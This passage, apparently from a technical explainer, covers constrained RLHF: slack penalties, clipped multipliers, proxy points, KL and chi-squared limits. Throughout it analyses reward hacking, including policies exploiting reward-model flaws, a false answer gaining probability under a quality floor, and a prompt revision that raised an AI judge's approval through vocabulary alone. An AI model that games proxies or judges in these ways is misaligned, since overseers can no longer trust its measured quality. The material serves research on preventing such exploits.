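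Mathematicians also call it relaxing a problem when they enlarge the set of permitted solutions. Replacing per-prompt limits with an average limit relaxes the problem in this sense. Suppose the floors in the two-prompt example are 0.65 on A and 0.75 on B. No answer to B scores above 0.7, so no policy meets both floors, but a policy with a single multiplier of 5.66 can reach an average quality of 0.70, the average of the two floors. Quality on B is then 0.581. A developer who tracked only the average would see that limit met and not learn that the floor on B was impossible to meet.

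The remaining option is to lower the floor from b(x) to b(x) − u(x), where the *slack* u(x) ≥ 0 can differ between prompts.

### What an impossible floor does to the multiplier

Even a policy that always gives the plain answer to B falls 0.05 short of a floor of 0.75. With a step size of 1, every update therefore adds at least 0.05 to λ(B), so λ(B) reaches 50 within 1,000 updates and keeps growing. The dual function for this prompt has no minimum, as was also true for an average floor of 0.81.

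Per-prompt limits are prone to this problem because one impossible floor makes the whole set infeasible. If one prompt in a thousand has an impossible floor, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 0.005% chance of including none. Some floors will be too high because of sampling error. Others will conflict, for instance when annotators label one of two nearly identical prompts harmful and the other harmless, so the same refusal has to be likely on one and unlikely on the other. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which sets limits on a forecasting model's losses, points out that there may be no model that meets every limit if the limits are too strict, whereas unconstrained training always has a best model.

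If the policy can treat each prompt separately, the damage stays on B, where the policy ends up always giving the plain answer and earns no reward. In a shared network, the damage can spread to other prompts. In the extreme case where the network cannot distinguish A from B, the growing multiplier on B pushes the showy answer's probability towards zero on both prompts, and the expected reward falls from 1.762 to 0. The policy stops giving showy answers on A even though it would have met A's floor without any limit.

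Large multipliers also make training unstable. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* deals with this by rescaling the combined objective, much as Safe RLHF does, but the reward's share of the total, 1/(1 + λ), still shrinks towards zero if the limit cannot be met.

A multiplier can be huge even when its floor is attainable. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the multiplier at a data point is how strongly its limit affects the best achievable objective, divided by the probability of drawing that point. Suppose the floor on B is an attainable 0.55, the network cannot distinguish the prompts, and B makes up 1% of them. B's multiplier then has to be 5.16/0.01 = 516, because the other 99% of prompts all pull the shared policy towards the showy answer.

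### Putting a price on slack

If slack were free, training would loosen every limit that lowers the reward. The relaxed problem therefore charges a cost c(u), which rises with the slack:

maximise J(π) − E[ c(u(x)) ] subject to E_y[ q(x,y) ] ≥ b(x) − u(x) for every prompt x.

This problem is always feasible, because enough slack makes any policy acceptable. Slater's condition holds for the same reason, so the multipliers stay finite.

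The multiplier λ(x) is the gain in J per unit by which the floor falls. It pays to add slack as long as this gain exceeds the marginal cost, so the best positive slack satisfies

λ(x) = c′(u(x))

where c′ is the slope of the cost. If the multiplier is below c′(0) with no slack at all, the floor stays where it is.

The penalty c(u) also changes the dual problem. The relaxed Lagrangian contains the extra terms λu − c(u), and the dual function takes their maximum over u ≥ 0. With a quadratic penalty κu², that maximum is at u = λ/(2κ) and adds λ²/(4κ) to the dual function. The multipliers minimise this function, so the added term regularises them by discouraging large values. With a linear penalty γu, the maximum is zero if λ ≤ γ and infinite otherwise, so λ can never exceed γ. The classic example of this cap is the soft-margin support vector machine, a classifier with a linear penalty on the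 amount by which each training example falls short of a required margin.

On prompt B with a floor of 0.75 and a cost of 10u², the optimality condition is λ = 20u. The showy answer then has odds of exp(2 − 12u) to 1, and the slack has to equal the remaining shortfall:

u = 0.05 + 0.6p

where p is the showy answer's probability. The solution is u = 0.234, which gives λ = 4.69 and a quality of 0.516. With a cost of 5u the calculation is easier. The multiplier stops at 5, the odds are exp(−1) to 1, and quality is 0.539 with a slack of 0.211. The table adds a slightly higher linear cost and the attainable floor of 0.55.

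| Cost of slack | Floor on B | Multiplier | Slack | Quality on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10u² | 0.75 | 4.69 | 0.234 | 0.516 |
| 5u | 0.75 | 5 | 0.211 | 0.539 |
| 6u | 0.75 | 6 | 0.151 | 0.599 |
| 10u² | 0.55 | 3.21 | 0.161 | 0.389 |
| 5u | 0.55 | 5 | 0.011 | 0.539 |
| 6u | 0.55 | 5.16 | 0 | 0.550 |

A slack of 0.05 would have made the floor of 0.75 attainable, but all three penalties lead to a slack of at least 0.15. The relaxed problem trades slack off against the objective instead of finding the nearest feasible limit, and gaining the last few hundredths of quality on B would lower the objective by more than it would reduce the penalty. A linear penalty of 10u would bring the slack down to 0.061.

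The quadratic penalty also loosens the floor of 0.55, which the policy could have met, because a small amount of slack adds almost nothing to the penalty. The linear penalty of 6u leaves that floor unchanged. But once a multiplier reaches the cap, the level of the floor no longer affects quality. With a penalty of 5u, quality on B is 0.539 whether the floor is 0.55 or 0.75, because the limit has become a fixed weight of 5 on quality.

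For any given policy, the permissible slack with the lowest penalty is exactly the shortfall. Substituting it into the objective turns the linear penalty on slack into the exact penalty on expected shortfall described earlier, and the quadratic penalty on slack into an ordinary quadratic penalty. A developer can therefore relax limits without introducing a slack variable.

The quality achieved under a given penalty depends on what else the network has to do. In the network that cannot distinguish A from B, a penalty of 5u gives the showy answer a probability of 0.622, and quality on B is only 0.327. That is better than losing all reward on both prompts, but the slack on B now also depends on the reward available on A.

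### Resilient constrained learning

Engineers used penalised slack in control problems before it was applied to language models. *Resilient Control* (2020) considers a system that can no longer do its original task after a severe disruption. This would count as a failure under robust control, but a resilient controller modifies its requirements, trading performance against a measure of violation.

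Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, turned this idea into a training method that adapts the limits while the model learns. They gave conditions under which a balance exists between the gain from loosening the limits and the penalty for doing so, and an algorithm for finding it. They tested the method on image classifiers that had to ignore several kinds of change to an image, and on federated learning, in which a model trains on data held in separate places. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to agents, for cases where developers cannot specify suitable limits before training.

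The version for language models is a variant of the per-example method in *Every Sample Counts*. Hounie and colleagues add a slack cost of κu² to their augmented Lagrangian, whose quadratic term has weight α. Solving for the slack multiplies each example's training weight by κ/(α + κ). Unless the example is well above its floor, the multiplier update becomes

λ_new = λ + η( κv − λ/2 )/( α + κ )

where v is the shortfall and η the step size. The term −λ/2 stops an impossible example from driving its multiplier up for ever. If the shortfall stays at v, the multiplier settles at 2κv, which is the marginal cost of that much slack. (The paper's printed update divides the λ term by an additional κ, which is inconsistent with its own proof.)

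In the safety task, the unrelaxed method was already close to a quadratic penalty with a weight of 1,000. The relaxed method was close to the same penalty with a weight of κ, which was at most 20. The next table compares the two. The win rate is against the starting model on ordinary instructions, the refusals are on held-out harmful prompts, and the last column is the share of answers that Safe RLHF's cost model rated harmless on a separate set of prompts.

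| Limit | Win rate | Refusals | Rated harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per example, no slack | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Per example, κ = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Per example, κ = 10 | 48.4% | 49.3% | 61.2% |
| Per example, κ = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |
| Average, strict | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Average, medium | 44.2% | 70.0% | 88.0% |
| Average, loose | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |

With κ = 20, the win rate rose by 1.8 percentage points and refusals of harmful prompts fell by 27. The win rates are reported without error ranges, so the gain could be chance, but the drop in refusals is far too large for that. The model without slack had already refused nearly every harmful prompt, so infeasible limits were not the main problem. The quadratic penalty mostly loosened limits that the model could meet.

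Hounie and colleagues state that the relaxed models outperform average limits at higher refusal rates. The model with κ = 20 had a better win rate than the model with the medium average limit and refused slightly more often, but the cost model rated 11 percentage points fewer of its answers harmless. The loose average limit gave almost the same win rate as κ = 5, with nearly twice as many refusals.

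Slack makes more sense in the re-ranking task, where a somewhat worse ranking does no serious harm. All the relaxed models in the table below had a required margin of 3.

| Limit | Mean reciprocal rank | Average tokens, top three passages |
|---|---|---|
| Per example, margin 3, no slack | 0.743 | 67.0 |
| Per example, margin 1, no slack | 0.727 | 62.1 |
| Per example, κ = 10 | 0.706 | 58.8 |
| Per example, κ = 1 | 0.678 | 56.1 |
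| Per example, κ = 0.1 | 0.458 | 43.7 |
| Average margin 90 | 0.638 | 56.5 |
| Average margin 50 | 0.505 | 44.8 |

With κ = 1, the relaxed model ranked passages clearly better than the model with the average limit of 90 and chose slightly shorter ones. This advantage disappeared for the shortest passages. The model with a margin of 1 is a more informative comparison because its limit is loosened equally for every query. Its trade-off between ranking quality and length was about the same as that of the relaxed models, or slightly better. The results therefore show that κ is a convenient control, but not that choosing the slack for each query is better than lowering the margin for all of them.

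In the tool-calling task, slack made little difference. The Llama model's average F1 score rose from 78.5 to 78.8, which is within the error range.

### Clipping the multipliers

A linear cost is even simpler to implement. Boero and colleagues prove that keeping every multiplier between 0 and γ gives the dual of the problem in which slack u has a cost of γu. Training runs as before, except that the algorithm clips any multiplier above γ to γ. Ma and colleagues had treated a multiplier above 2 as a sign that a limit was impossible. With clipping, such a threshold instead sets how much of the objective training will give up to tighten a limit by one unit. Every example with positive slack has its multiplier at γ, so a developer can list these examples after training.

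Boero and colleagues call this relaxation sparse because a linear cost tends to put the slack on a limited subset of the data. The size of that subset depends on γ. In one of their examples, the goal is to find the number θ closest to 1 that is no larger than any x between 0 and 1, with squared distance as the loss. The only solution is θ = 0, since x can be arbitrarily close to 0. With N sampled values of x, only the constraint from the smallest one binds. Its multiplier is 2N(1 − x_min), which is nearly 2,000 for a thousand samples and grows with the dataset.

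Now suppose x is uniformly distributed and the multipliers are capped at γ. Setting the derivative of (θ − 1)² + γθ²/2 to zero gives

θ = 2/(2 + γ)

and this is also the fraction of points whose limits the solution breaks. A cap of 100 loosens 2% of the limits, while a cap of 10 loosens 17% of them.

Clipping can improve a model when some of the limits are wrong. For example, Boero and colleagues fit a polynomial to noisy samples of a sine wave and require the curve to pass within a fixed distance of every sample. A curve that meets every limit bends to follow the noise. With multipliers clipped at 1.3, the curve falls outside the allowed distance for a small fraction of the samples, but it is smoother and closer to the underlying wave. Clipping also tightens the paper's bound on how far training results can differ from performance on new data.

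The main experiment trained a classifier to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a programming task. The tasks came from two collections, MBPP and the much less common HumanEval. Each example had a ceiling on its loss. The unclipped method gave HumanEval examples larger multipliers, as the formula for rare data predicts. Compared with ordinary training on the average loss, the clipped method (γ = 1) raised accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% in relative terms and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. The loss on MBPP rose by 41.1%, but mostly on examples that the classifier still got right. Because the baseline had no limits, these figures measure the combined effect of per-example limits and clipping, not the effect of clipping alone.

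### When slack goes to dangerous prompts

Learned slack loosens limits most on the prompts where they bind hardest. With a quadratic penalty, the slack is proportional to the multiplier. With a linear penalty, it appears only where the multiplier would otherwise exceed the cap. The points that receive the most slack are noise in the polynomial example, but in a safety task they may be the prompts on which the reward model most strongly prefers a harmful answer.

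With a loosened limit, a flaw in the reward model can push quality far below the floor. Suppose prompt B has a floor of 0.55 and a slack penalty of 6u, which is high enough for the policy to meet the floor exactly. A flaw then raises the showy answer's score from 2 to 6. Holding quality at 0.55 would now take a multiplier of 11.83, but the slack penalty caps it at 6. The showy answer's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.917, and quality falls to 0.15. A strict limit would have kept quality at 0.55 despite the flaw.

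The slack depends on the proxy reward, whether or not that reward reflects any benefit to users. This seems to me a strong objection, because a limit should guard against errors in the reward. A developer cannot tell from a high multiplier alone whether the floor is impossible to meet, the label is wrong or a bad answer is scoring too well.

Developers could instead let the penalty vary between prompts. With a linear penalty of γ(x)u, each prompt has its own cap, and a cap of 12 on B would have withstood the inflated reward. But the developer has to know which prompts are dangerous and how large an error in the reward to expect. The cap is also a weight on quality, in units of reward per unit of quality, so choosing it brings back part of the weight-setting problem that limits were meant to solve. The problem is milder here because a cap has no effect until meeting a limit would sacrifice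 more reward per unit of quality than the cap allows. Developers could start with a single cap, train once, and review the prompts that reach it to decide which should get a higher cap or a lower floor.

For some categories, such as help with violent crime, the developer can forbid slack. An acceptable answer must then always exist, or the multipliers will again grow without bound. Refusals make strict safety limits feasible, at least when each prompt can be treated separately. They don't resolve conflicts between mislabelled prompts, so strict categories need cleaner labels than relaxed ones. The developer could sensibly set strict limits on harm and allow penalised slack on quality or length. Hounie and colleagues used the same κ for all examples within each run, so the drop in refusals from 99.8% to 73.0% shows the danger of uniform slack but doesn't test a mixed scheme.

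Abstention extends the same idea to prompts that are hard but harmless. The developer keeps the floor but lets the model say that it cannot answer reliably, and gives that reply a passing score. If abstaining counts as a quality of 0.8 on prompt B, the floor of 0.75 becomes feasible. The best other answer scores 0.7, so the policy has to abstain at least half the time. For a question about drug doses, this may well be better than allowing a slack of 0.05 and answering every time, but someone who wants a first draft of a letter would probably prefer the imperfect answer.

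The developer also chooses the score of 0.8, and if that score is generous, the model can easily meet any floor by abstaining. It may then abstain on prompts it could have answered well, especially if similar prompts share a network. Hounie and colleagues guard against the equivalent problem in their safety task by setting a ceiling on the probability of refusing each harmless prompt. For abstention, a ceiling on the average probability across prompts may work better, because it lets the model abstain often on the few prompts it cannot answer and rarely on the rest.

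## Using limits to keep a proxy reward from being over-optimised

When a flaw inflated the showy answer's reward on prompt B, a strict floor still kept quality at 0.55. Limits can protect against a faulty proxy more generally only if the proxy tracks the true goal for some range of policies, a limit can keep training within that range, and developers can find out where the range ends.

Reward models do seem to be more reliable within a certain range of answers. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B against a small reward model and used a larger "gold" model in place of human judgement. They sorted the answers produced during training by whether every token was a plausible continuation, given the reward model's training data. Both reward models then compared each answer with the original model's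 answer to the same prompt. Across three runs, the small model agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of comparisons when the new answer was plausible, but on only 58–62% when it was not. Guessing would give 50%. The share of implausible answers grew during training.

As a proxy is optimised, true quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to earlier work on selecting among sampled answers cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). A proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant gives every answer the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. If a proxy already scores bad answers above good ones among those the reference policy commonly gives, there may be no range in which optimising it is safe.

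### Proxy points

Moskovitz and colleagues tested the whole argument in what they believe was the first study of over-optimisation with several reward models at once. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. METEOR measures how closely a reply matches the wording of the original human reply, allowing for synonyms. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as asking a question or giving information, and 0 otherwise. They used the average of six other metrics, three for wording and three for diversity, as a stand-in for true quality.

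The team first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose until the reward reached a certain value, then fell. The team calls that value the reward's *proxy point*.

Training on one reward also changes the other, so the two proxy points depend on each other. Suppose the true score is 2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab, where a and b are the scores from two reward models that partly measure the same thing. If b stays at zero while training raises a, the true score peaks at a = 1. If b rises half as fast as a, it peaks at a = 0.86. By symmetry, the same is true for b. Setting both a and b to the peaks found separately gives a true score of 1 in the first case and 1.22 in the second, while the best possible score is 1.33, at a = b = 0.67.

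Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards, and took its highest point as their pair of thresholds, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. These worked better than thresholds located separately. They then compared five training methods:

| Method | Objective | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards | Average KL close to a target |
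| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance of each reward from its proxy point | None |
| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the rewards | Each reward at most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL | Each reward at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL | Each reward exactly at its proxy point |

μ-PPO can use a floor to keep a reward from overshooting because its objective is to stay close to the reference policy, and raising the reward beyond the floor does not serve that objective. However, the two rewards are correlated, so meeting one floor can push the other reward too high, as happened with the intent score. ξ-PPO's multipliers, unlike the multiplier on a quality floor, can turn negative and push a reward back down after it overshoots.

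As with a quality floor, if training were exact, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO would reach policies that KL-penalised training could also reach with suitable fixed weights. The limits help by finding those weights and stopping the optimisation at the right strength.

The team trained each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. To make the comparison fair, it chose the fixed weights for PPO and PPO-SAT from ten preliminary runs, the same number it had used to find the proxy points. μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did worse, and its multipliers and rewards oscillated. When training ran three times as long, ξ-PPO was also more stable than PPO, whose weights had been tuned for the shorter run.

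The thresholds had to be fairly accurate. When they were 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. Performance also suffered when they were 10% too high, because of how the method bounds its multipliers. Each multiplier is at most 1, and the weight on staying close to the reference policy is 2 minus their sum. If training cannot reach the thresholds, both multipliers rise towards 1 and that weight falls towards zero, so almost nothing restrains training on the two proxies.

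### Finding the points during a single run

Ten preliminary runs take a lot of compute, so Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the thresholds while the model trained. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs no gradients. It starts with three pairs of thresholds, trains the model towards each pair and measures the evaluation score. It then replaces the worst pair, usually by reflecting it through the midpoint of the other two, and repeats. Each attempt could use at most an eighth of the run, to limit the time spent on thresholds the model couldn't reach.

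The search took 256,000 steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final one. The resulting model performed well. But the range of attainable thresholds was small, and the starting pairs of thresholds were close to the initial model's scores. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that one of the first three pairs may already have been reasonable. In one run, the search settled on a local maximum and missed the best pair.

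All of these methods need a trusted evaluation to locate the proxy points. In practice this would probably mean pausing training to collect human ratings. A developer who can do that could instead stop training when the ratings start to fall, which is simpler. Limits have an advantage over early stopping when there are several rewards, because one may reach its proxy point long before another, so no single stopping time suits both.

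The experiment is also weaker evidence about human preferences than it may appear, because Moskovitz and colleagues chose the evaluation metrics so that over-optimisation would occur with both rewards, and did not intend them to model what people like. The experiment shows that limits can work when over-optimisation happens and the evaluation is reliable, but it provides little evidence of how often these conditions hold.

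### The same score from different policies

Dai and colleagues later used ξ-PPO as a baseline, with a single learned reward model. They used the gold model's score to find the proxy point in several ordinary training runs, and took the most conservative value as the threshold. Training held the proxy reward near this threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. Answer lengths also varied unpredictably, more than with any other method in the comparison.

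Many policies can have the same proxy score. In the two-prompt example, a policy can reach an average reward of 1.2 by giving a showy answer 60% of the time on both prompts, or by giving one every time on B and 20% of the time on A. Quality on B is 0.34 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. Minimising KL should lead to the first policy, whose average KL is 0.02 instead of 0.44, so an exact optimiser would settle on one policy and the gold reward would stabilise. The drift therefore suggests that training was not finding the lowest-KL policy at the threshold. Because their runs had fewer updates, Dai and colleagues also replaced the smooth bound on the multipliers with simple clipping, which may have contributed to the instability.

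Their own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), limits what the policy writes rather than how high it scores. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. If it gives a token a probability below 0.0001, BSPO treats the token as unsupported and assigns the lowest possible value to the text that follows. Supported continuations keep their ordinary values. The gold reward rose steadily with BSPO for all three sizes of reward model tested, while most of the other methods over-optimised.

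In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, ordinary PPO's answers beat the original model's in 51% of comparisons halfway through training but only 47% at the end. BSPO's win rate rose from 58% to 62%. This supports marking out the region where the reward model is reliable, but plausibility is only a rough guide to that region, because the small model disagreed with the gold one about a quarter of the time even on plausible answers.

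### A cap for each prompt

Moskovitz and colleagues' thresholds apply to averages over all conversations, so a policy can overshoot on some and fall short on others. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, the source of the method for predicting quantiles described earlier, applies a soft cap to every answer. It replaces the reward with

u(x,y) = log σ( r(x,y) − r_ref(x) )

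where r_ref(x) is a reference score for the prompt, such as a quantile of the reference policy's scores. The new reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the answer to one with the reference score, or in other words that the answer is good enough.

The slope of u is σ(r_ref − r), which is 0.98 when the proxy reward is four units below the reference score, 0.5 at the reference score, and 0.02 four units above it. Training therefore concentrates on prompts where the model's answers are still poor. With an untransformed reward, raising an answer from good to apparently superb increases the objective as much as raising another from bad to adequate.

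A hard cap would use min( r, r_ref ) instead. The table gives the probability of the showy answer under each method as a flaw inflates that answer's reward, for prompt B with β = 1 and a reference score of 1.

| Reward for the showy answer | No cap | Hard cap | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.731 | 0.787 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.731 | 0.788 |

Both caps limit the damage from the proxy's flaw. The hard cap discards all differences above the reference score, including those that reflect real quality, so the choice among the tied answers depends on the reference policy. The log-sigmoid keeps the ranking but gives differences less weight as scores rise. Its advantage over the hard cap depends on whether the proxy's ranking of good answers still reflects their quality.

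Neither cap can replace the KL penalty. With β = 0.1, the odds of the showy answer over the plain one would be about 22,000 to 1 under the hard cap and could reach 500,000 to 1 under the log-sigmoid, because even a small difference in reward changes the odds greatly when the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is small. The caps also don't enforce a quality floor, and quality on B is below 0.27 in every row of the table.

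The transformation also helps when combining several rewards. If two judgements are independent, adding their log-probabilities gives the log-probability that an answer is good enough on both. A very high helpfulness score cannot make up for a very low safety score. In experiments on training models for helpfulness and harmlessness together, the transformed rewards gave substantial improvements over untransformed ones.

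### Judges suited to the task

A cap limits the reward from an exploit but doesn't detect it. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024) describes constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), which uses a mixture of judges to check each answer against constraints chosen for its task. A mathematical answer has to match the known solution, and code has to pass unit tests. Other judges, some of them language models, check for factual errors, unsafe content or needless refusals. In one version, an answer that violates a constraint gets zero, while one that passes gets a score between 0 and 1 relative to a baseline answer. The constraints apply to individual responses, so a high score from the reward model cannot compensate for a failed check.

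Xu and colleagues found that ordinary PPO was prone to severe reward hacking on popular coding benchmarks and that CGPO avoided it. Coding suits this approach because running a program measures much of what the user wants, while a reward model that scores the code without running it can easily overrate a solution that looks right. Developers have no comparable test for open-ended advice or creative writing.

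### When a few prompts use most of the KL budget

A limit on distance from the reference policy can restrain exploits that nobody has anticipated, whereas judges need to be told what to look for. The usual KL term often works as such a limit. As Moskovitz and colleagues point out, many implementations raise its weight when KL exceeds a target and lower it otherwise, so the weight behaves like a Lagrange multiplier.

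But when the target applies to the average over prompts, training can distribute the KL unevenly. With an average KL of 0.5, a policy could have a KL of 10 on 5% of prompts and zero on the rest. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives with probability p, its KL is −log p. A policy with a KL of 10 can therefore always give an answer that the reference policy gives only once in about 22,000 attempts. If the limit of 0.5 applied to each prompt, the policy could give that answer at most about 8% of the time.

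Training even has a reason to spend the budget unevenly. When β is large, the KL on a prompt is approximately

Var( r(x,y) ) / (2β²)

where the variance is over the reference policy's answers. Prompts with the widest spread of scores use the most KL. A flaw that gives one answer an extremely high score usually widens the spread, which directs more of the budget to a prompt on which the proxy is wrong.

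Best-of-n sampling avoids this because it draws the same number of candidates for every prompt. Wahi cites a bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on its KL divergence from the reference policy, which is 1.84 for 16 candidates. Best-of-n sampling also can't make any answer more than n times as likely as under the reference policy. With 16 candidates, an answer that the reference policy gives once in 22,000 attempts would appear at most 16 times in 22,000.

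A limit on distance from the reference policy can also be too strict in some directions and too loose in others, because it treats them all alike. Moving far from the reference policy is safe if the reward model is reliable along the way. Dai and colleagues found that KL penalties prevented over-optimisation only near the initial policy, while BSPO kept improving the gold reward at larger distances.

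### Chi-squared distance

KL is also lenient towards answers that the reference policy hardly ever gives. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 ], with y drawn from π,

uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm. Suppose a trained policy gives an answer 1% of the time that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts. The ratio is 10,000. This answer adds 0.01 × log 10,000 = 0.09 to the KL but 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to the chi-squared divergence.

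Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a theoretical reason for preferring chi-squared. They define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves. In one of their simulations, average vehicle speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as the self-driving cars behave much like human drivers. After training on this proxy, the cars block a motorway's on-ramp, which keeps motorway traffic flowing freely but leaves the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

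Let ρ > 0 be the correlation, and measure every gain over the reference policy in standard deviations of the reference policy's scores. Their theorem gives

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) χ² ) ) / ρ.

The proof uses the fact that, after standardisation, the proxy equals ρ times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). Shifting probability between answers can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. If the average proxy reward rises by more than the error can account for, the average true reward must have risen too. With ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, for example, the error can account for a proxy gain of at most 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125.

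In the language model experiment, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The reference policy's median true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is about half the standard deviation across the five KL runs, which was 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight for each penalty using the true reward. The experiment strongly supports using some penalty but only weakly supports choosing chi-squared over KL.

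The choice of what to compare mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, where higher scores are better, the reference policy scored −72.6. A KL penalty on individual actions gave −73.4, while a chi-squared penalty on how often the agent reached each combination of patient state and action gave −47.6. Slightly lower doses look harmless one at a time, but together they can take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of comparison are the same for a model that gives one answer to one prompt.

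### A guarantee for the worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the argument around. They consider every possible true reward that has a correlation of ρ with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In the same units as before, the guarantee becomes

true gain ≥ ρ · proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² ).

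This time the true reward is split into a part that follows the proxy and an unrelated remainder. Producing the proxy gain requires some of the policy's shift, and that portion of the shift cannot also reduce the remainder, so the formula subtracts it from χ². With the numbers above, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.125 to 0.14. The resulting penalty is also stricter than the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' objective when the proxy is poor. Relative to the standardised proxy reward, its weight at ρ = 0.4 is 2.29, compared with 0.92 in their objective. At ρ = 0.9 the weights are nearly equal, 0.48 and 0.44.

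Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method across their test environments, including one with a language model. Their method optimises worst-case reward, so this result mainly shows that the optimisation works. They describe their policies only as competitive on the true reward. They found that the earlier method often underestimated how far the policy had moved, because the network that estimates the probability ratios had not been trained for long enough.

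Both guarantees depend on ρ, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it, and they searched over several values. For a policy that has raised the proxy reward, assuming a higher ρ always gives a better guarantee, so overestimating the correlation creates false confidence. A developer could estimate ρ from a sample of trusted ratings, but this requires the same evaluation that proxy points need.

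A high correlation can also be misleading when prompts differ in difficulty, as in this example:

| Prompt and answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, showy | 4 | 3 |
| A, plain | 3 | 4 |
| B, showy | 1 | 0 |
| B, plain | 0 | 1 |

If the reference policy gives all four answers equally often, the correlation is 0.8. But it comes entirely from the difference between the prompts, and the policy has no control over which prompts it receives. On each prompt the proxy scores the worse answer higher, so any increase in the proxy reward lowers the true reward by the same amount. The theorems still hold, since the guaranteed gains are negative here. However, a developer who saw only the correlation might think this is a good proxy. Measuring the correlation among answers to the same prompt would be more informative.

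### Exploits outside the metric

The main objection to limiting a secondary metric is that the limit blocks only exploits that the metric can detect. Laidlaw and colleagues make a related criticism of constrained training in general, that it moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

A limit can even make an exploit more common if the quality metric does not detect it. Suppose prompt B has a third answer that is well written but false. The reward model gives it 3, and the quality metric, which does not check facts, gives it 0.7, the same as the plain answer. The reference policy gives the false answer 10% of the time and each of the others 45%. With β = 1, the results are as follows.

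| Training | Plain | Showy | False | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Reward only | 8% | 57% | 35% | 0.36 |
| Quality floor of 0.55 | 14% | 25% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Quality floor of 0.55, reward capped at 1 | 47% | 25% | 28% | 0.55 |

The floor makes showy answers less likely, as intended, but most of the probability it removes from them goes to the false answer, which has a higher reward than the plain one and the same measured quality. Measured quality rises from 0.36 to 0.55 while the share of false answers nearly doubles. This can happen even if the metric measures the properties it covers without error.

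Adding a limit on factual errors would close this gap, and CGPO's results on coding suggest that targeted limits can be very effective. But developers have to know about an exploit before they can write a limit for it. The capped reward in the last row is useful because it doesn't require that knowledge. It removes the false answer's advantage over the showy one and most of its advantage over the plain one. Even so, the false answer is almost three times as common as it was under the reference policy.

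Limiting how far a policy can move from the reference policy also guards against unknown exploits, but it works best on exploits that the reference policy rarely uses. Wahi argues that distance alone does not determine how vulnerable a system is, because a small change in behaviour can concentrate on an exploit that is already close to its current behaviour. For example, if the reference policy gives a bad answer half the time, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence from the reference of only 0.69 nats.

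Wahi describes a deployed system whose prompt was revised without changing the model's parameters. The revision raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, because the explanations now used the judge's preferred vocabulary. A separate measurement showed that the system had not become more precise at identifying defects.

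## When the measure of quality is itself a proxy

Most quality and safety scores can be exploited in the same way as the AI judge in Wahi's example, because developers train them on human labels or comparisons. A floor guarantees a minimum score but not good answers for every user, because the score can differ from true quality, users' prompts can differ from the training prompts, and the average can be good even when the model fails on a single prompt.

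### A filter followed by a maximum

Errors in the quality score are easiest to analyse in *constrained best-of-N*, which samples N answers to a prompt, drops those that fail a learned check and returns the remaining answer with the highest proxy reward. A high reward cannot make up for a low quality score here, as it can in selection with a calibrated multiplier. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term *safety hacking* for cases where the returned answer passes the check but is unsafe.

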